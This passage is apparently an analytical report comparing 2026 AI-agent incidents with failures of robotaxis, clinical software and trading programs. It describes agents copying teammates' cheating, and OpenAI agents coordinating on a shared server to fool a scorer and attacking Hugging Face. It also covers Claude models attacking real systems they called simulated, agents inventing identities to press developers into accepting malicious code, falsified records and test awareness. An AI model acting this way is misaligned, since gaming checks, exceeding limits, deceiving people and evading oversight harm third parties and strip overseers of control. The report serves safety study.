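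Some of the agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent of these cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, which suggests that the agents were not just learning what the checker would accept. Seeing the method, or seeing that a teammate was willing to use it, may have been enough. Agents that had started to cheat also kept cheating on new tasks.

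Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The experiments in which agents saw a teammate cheat are better evidence that one agent's conduct changes another's, because neighbours in a network might cheat for a shared reason, such as an unusually hard task.

Cheating of this kind spreads widely only above a threshold, much like the selling loop in the Flash Crash. As a rough simplification, suppose that each honest agent who sees a given cheater's work has a 44 percent chance of copying it. If two honest agents see the work, each cheater produces 0.88 new cheaters on average, and the cheating dies out. If three see it, each cheater produces 1.32, and the cheating spreads until few honest agents are left. A company could move from the first case to the second by letting its agents read more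 of one another's work, without changing the agents themselves.

Testing a single agent would miss this copying, just as testing one pricing program misses collusion. It is still uncertain how often agents would copy cheating in real workplaces, because the rate may depend on the task, what the agents can see and how they expect people to respond. A company could measure the rate in its own system by placing a known cheat in one agent's work and counting how many other agents copy it.

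## Incidents with general agents, compared with the three sectors

Before Vaid published those experiments, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had helped one another cheat without any researcher arranging it, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on another company. This was the largest of several incidents in 2026 in which general agents exceeded limits people had set for them. Most of the best-documented incidents happened in security tests, where developers switch off some safeguards to measure how well a model can break into computers. Robotaxis, medical software and trading programs had been failing in public for years, so someone who had studied those failures might have expected these incidents.

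### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret code. They could all reach a shared software server, and they used it to leave messages for one another and to get onto the internet. OpenAI had assumed that each agent was working alone on an isolated computer.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

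Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted method. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, turns these figures into a ratio:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

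An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any task. But they had read the test's published description and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. Much of their later work was an attempt to fool this scorer, and according to METR they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

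OpenAI says the agents broke in to look for solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation, that they were trying to fool the scorer, fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had already decided that their tasks had no solution. Hiding the answers better would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but an agent trying to fool the scorer would still have a reason to break in.

The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours joined in anyway.

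OpenAI missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to a test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after a separate alert about its internal systems.

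METR's account has weaknesses too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, though OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. The records were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found no lies in the agents' analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any.

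### Claude models on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, as Willison (2026) noted. Anthropic has since found four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, the earliest in January 2026. It had noticed none of them at the time. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four, so it ran a second search of 481 million.

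In all four, Anthropic assumed that the model had no internet connection, and the instructions told the model so. One outside firm had built all the tests, and a configuration mistake left the connection open. Each model was trying to retrieve a secret code from a fictional target, and none pursued anything beyond that. They responded to the real internet in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one.
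- An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command didn't work. Bouke quotes Anthropic's account that it tried to give up seven more times.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

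In July Anthropic described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that diagnosis in September. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the task history, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers edited the record to make the danger clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

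Anthropic now blames recklessness and reasoning biased towards finishing the task. It concedes that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The new diagnosis is based on experiments and deserves more confidence than the old one, but it is still a company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

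### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses deliberately permissive conditions with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*, so its agents did not have to bypass a barrier to get online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own cases, where the agents had access by accident. The only limit AISI relied on was the task, a security challenge, and nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, according to Out-Law.

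In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reports that the agents tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainers into accepting it. The agents were still trying to solve the challenge, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led them to believe that no proper solution existed.

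AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, according to dates that Willison (2026) quotes from its technical paper. The project's developer had rejected the code, and AISI knows of no harm. AISI has since searched around 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents could reach these people because AISI's conditions were loose, but that doesn't explain why the agents deceived them.

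### Three catalogues of incidents

A few famous cases can't show what usually goes wrong with agents. Three groups of researchers have compiled larger collections of cases, using very different rules for what to include.

| Catalogue | What qualifies | Evidence required | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouke's audit | A language-model agent caused, or tried to cause, an effect outside the scope its operator allowed | A report by the developer, the tester or a public body | 22 |
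| Agent Incident Registry | An autonomous system acted, exposed a weakness, misled a person who relied on it, or failed a security test | A source with a quotation that establishes the event | 487 |
| Taxonomy of human-agent failures | A deployed agent harmed or failed people who used or encountered it | An entry in one of two public databases, checked against the reports it links to | 695 |

Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in deployment, and the rest happened in tests and training. This may be because deployed agents have safeguards that testers switched off. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers get. But the rule about evidence also favours tests, because a developer keeps and studies the records of its own tests, while a customer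 whose agent misbehaves seldom publishes a technical report.

The 22 entries aren't independent either. At least six come from tests built by a single supplier that involved models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Another entry covers all the cases in an earlier METR report, which contained dozens of incidents according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

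*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope. Real harm occurred in 38 percent of its records, but this figure mostly reflects who reports. Only five of the 285 records of weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated involved harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records. Among generative systems that acted, harm is also much more common in records of fully autonomous systems (54 percent) than in those of assistants (8 percent). These two groups reach the registry by different routes, and Kumar and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to autonomy.

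The most useful part of the registry for alignment is the 92 failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that an attacker triggers every case in InjecAgent. A developer who relied on that test would learn nothing about agents that fail without an attacker.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two databases that draw mostly on press reports. They define an agent broadly enough to include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist in 2023 that it loved him. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had not selected and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, so the taxonomy covers roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents in the databases.

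The databases have gaps. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with the word "agent" in the title, 20 from one database and 16 from the other, and only six appeared in both. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. The same method gives a total of 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 incidents, compared with the 30 recorded in the two databases combined. This assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. The true number is probably higher, since both databases rely on the press and tend to miss the same obscure cases.

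Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 types and found every type both when people were involved at each step and when the agent worked mostly alone. The agent's level of autonomy affected the consequences of an incident more than the type of incident. When Amazon's Kiro agent got around a rule requiring two people to approve a change, it cut off a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had never used the agent.

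Adding the three totals together would probably count at least one event three times. In July 2025, a programming agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, and all three catalogues appear to include that incident. None of the catalogues gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents did similar work without trouble.

### Failures with a precedent

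The table compares the 2026 incidents with the three sectors, one class of failure at a time.

| Class | Closest sector case | General agents | Could the sector record have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Uber's braking rule, Epic's sepsis model | Agents worked on fooling a scorer instead of doing the task | Yes, but not that they would attack another company to do it |
| Unfamiliar situation | Uber's car drives on without identifying what is ahead | Mythos 5 attacks real systems that it describes as simulated | Carrying on in doubt, yes; explaining the doubt away, no |
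| Override | Waymo's car at police hand signals | Agents broke test rules that their reasoning acknowledged | Partly |
| Oversight | Knight's unread emails, Citigroup's 284 alerts | OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alert | Yes |
| Interaction | Flash Crash, San Francisco power failure | About 700 agents joined one attack | Failing together, yes; dividing up the work, no |
| Concealment | None by a machine | Agents falsified records and invented people | No |

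One of the closest similarities between general agents and the three sectors is that systems continue past a restriction. A Waymo that drove between cones and an agent that left its test both seem to have prioritized finishing the task over a limit on how to do it. A reader of Waymo's recall reports could reasonably have predicted that an agent with an impossible task would keep going unless its developers had given it an acceptable way to stop. In 13 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help, and in five others it is unclear from the reports whether it did.

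The eye-screening system IDx-DR returns no result when an image is too poor, which is a good way to stop. General agents can also benefit from a way to stop. Bouke cites an experiment that gave GPT-5 programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Letting it refer a task to a person reduced its cheating from 54 to 9 percent.

Bouke's mathematical model shows why giving up matters so much. Suppose an agent can't complete its task by permitted means. On each attempt it has a chance *e* of getting past its limits and a chance *g* of giving up. If nothing else stops it, the chance that it eventually gets past them is

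*e* / (*e* + *g*)

If *e* is 1 percent and the agent never gives up, it will eventually get out, with an 87 percent chance of doing so within 200 attempts. If it has a 5 percent chance of giving up at each attempt, its chance of ever getting out is about 17 percent.

The failures of human backup are even more alike. Knight's staff received 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and OpenAI's staff found the message board about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, staff had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI had far more time to act than Knight, let alone Uber's safety driver, so lack of time can't have been the main problem there.

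An overseer that relies on a system's own account of a case can inherit its mistakes. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth, which exclude the one with Opus 4.6. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real system was at risk. Medicine has a similar precedent in the clinicians who became less accurate when an AI gave them biased advice.

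Systems failing together is the third good match, though only a partial one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. If each of 10,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the agents share a message board, every agent that reads it can then follow, instead of only those that found a way themselves.

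OpenAI could have learned from the Flash Crash not to judge thousands of agents by testing one. But no failure in the three sectors involved the kind of coordination seen among OpenAI's agents. The trading programs only reacted to one another's orders, while OpenAI's agents handed out assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

### Failures the sectors could not have shown

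At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained entries an agent had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications it found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they meant to fool the scorer, not people. In the British test, however, the agents deceived people. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four incidents.

In all these cases, the agents deceived whoever they thought could stop them from passing. On this reading, the concealment grew out of a failure in the objective, which also occurs in the three sectors. But Uber's braking software had neither the means nor a motive to edit the car's records, so nobody could have learned from it that a system might try. Laboratory tests gave much better warning, since GPT-4 was already hiding insider trades from a fictional manager in 2023.

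The record may also understate concealment, because successful deception goes undetected. METR considers this unlikely for the week it studied, because if some deceptions had succeeded, it would have expected to find others that only partly succeeded.

Awareness of being tested has no precedent in the three sectors either. There is no sign that a Waymo detects test tracks and drives better on them. With language models, researchers have mostly worried that a model will behave well in tests and badly in real use. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, the instructions said that everything was simulated, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeating that claim.

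This makes the results of later tests hard to use. Anthropic rebuilt the situation in simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30 percent, and only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their rate outside tests could be close to zero if they can always recognise a real system, or close to 30 percent if they misjudge real systems as badly as Mythos 5 did.

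A reassuring result has the same problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. How well this predicts their behaviour in real work depends on whether the models treated the setting as real.

Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers questioning it about the incident had told it that no outside observer would see its answer. This is some evidence that the model was concealing information, even though it left its actions in the record for anyone to read.

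The last big difference from the three sectors is that general agents search for new ways around a limit. A Waymo enters a closed lane because it happens to come across one, not because it has searched the city for a way in. When Mythos 5 needed an account on a website and its first attempt to get one failed, it tried other methods until one worked. OpenAI closed one hole in its server in early July, and within days its agents had found another.

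Bouke writes the chance of getting past a limit on a given attempt as

*e* = *a* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something forbidden and *b* is the chance that the attempt works. For a robotaxi, *b* stays roughly the same from one closed lane to the next. An agent can learn from each failure, or from other agents, so *b* may rise as it goes on. A limit that has held a thousand times against accidents may therefore fail quickly against a search. Geofences and order limits have good records, but almost all of that experience is with systems that weren't looking for a way through.

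### Whether the matches were chosen after the fact

A weakness of all these comparisons is that they were made after the agents' actions were known. The six classes are broad, and each sector offers many failures to choose from. Suppose a reader takes 12 lessons from the sectors, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of fitting a new agent incident by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 percent, so finding a match would mean little.

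The objection most weakens the best apparent match, failed human backup. People miss warnings before a great many accidents, with or without software, so anyone could have predicted this failure without having heard of Knight Capital. The objection weakens the mismatches less, because a reader looking for resemblances would have wanted to find concealment in the sectors too.

At least one warning from the three sectors came before a similar failure with general agents. In June 2026 Koopman complained that Waymo kept making quick fixes, carrying on and having more incidents. In July OpenAI fixed its server and restarted its tests, and the agents got out again. But Koopman was writing about cars, and there is no record of anyone applying his point to OpenAI in advance. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack titled her essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise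 suggests that the three sectors had not made the attack easy to foresee, even for people who study AI risk for a living.

A fair test would use incidents that haven't happened yet. One group of forecasters would study the three sectors and then answer fixed questions about the next 50 agent incidents, giving a probability for each answer. A second group would study only a general history of industrial and software accidents, and a third would study only the laboratory experiments on AI. The organisers would decide in advance which incidents count, perhaps by Bouke's rule with more effort to find cases from deployment. People who hadn't seen the forecasts would code each incident. The questions would have to include some for which the sectors suggest the wrong answer, such as whether the agent hid anything.

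The organisers could score the forecasts by their average squared error, called the *Brier score* (lower is better). Suppose the forecasters are asked whether somebody received a warning before the harm and failed to act on it, and the sector group always says 80 percent while the group with the general history always says 60 percent. If the answer is yes in nine incidents out of ten, the sector group scores 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10 and the other group scores 0.18, so studying the sectors would have helped. But if the answer is yes in seven out of ten, both groups score 0.22, and the sector group has learned nothing useful about that question, even though its prediction usually came true.

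Such a test would need better incident reports than developers publish now. For nine of Bouke's 22 incidents, the reports don't show whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. The reports also omit how many forbidden attempts failed before one worked, so readers can't distinguish an agent that rarely makes such attempts from one that makes them constantly but is usually blocked.
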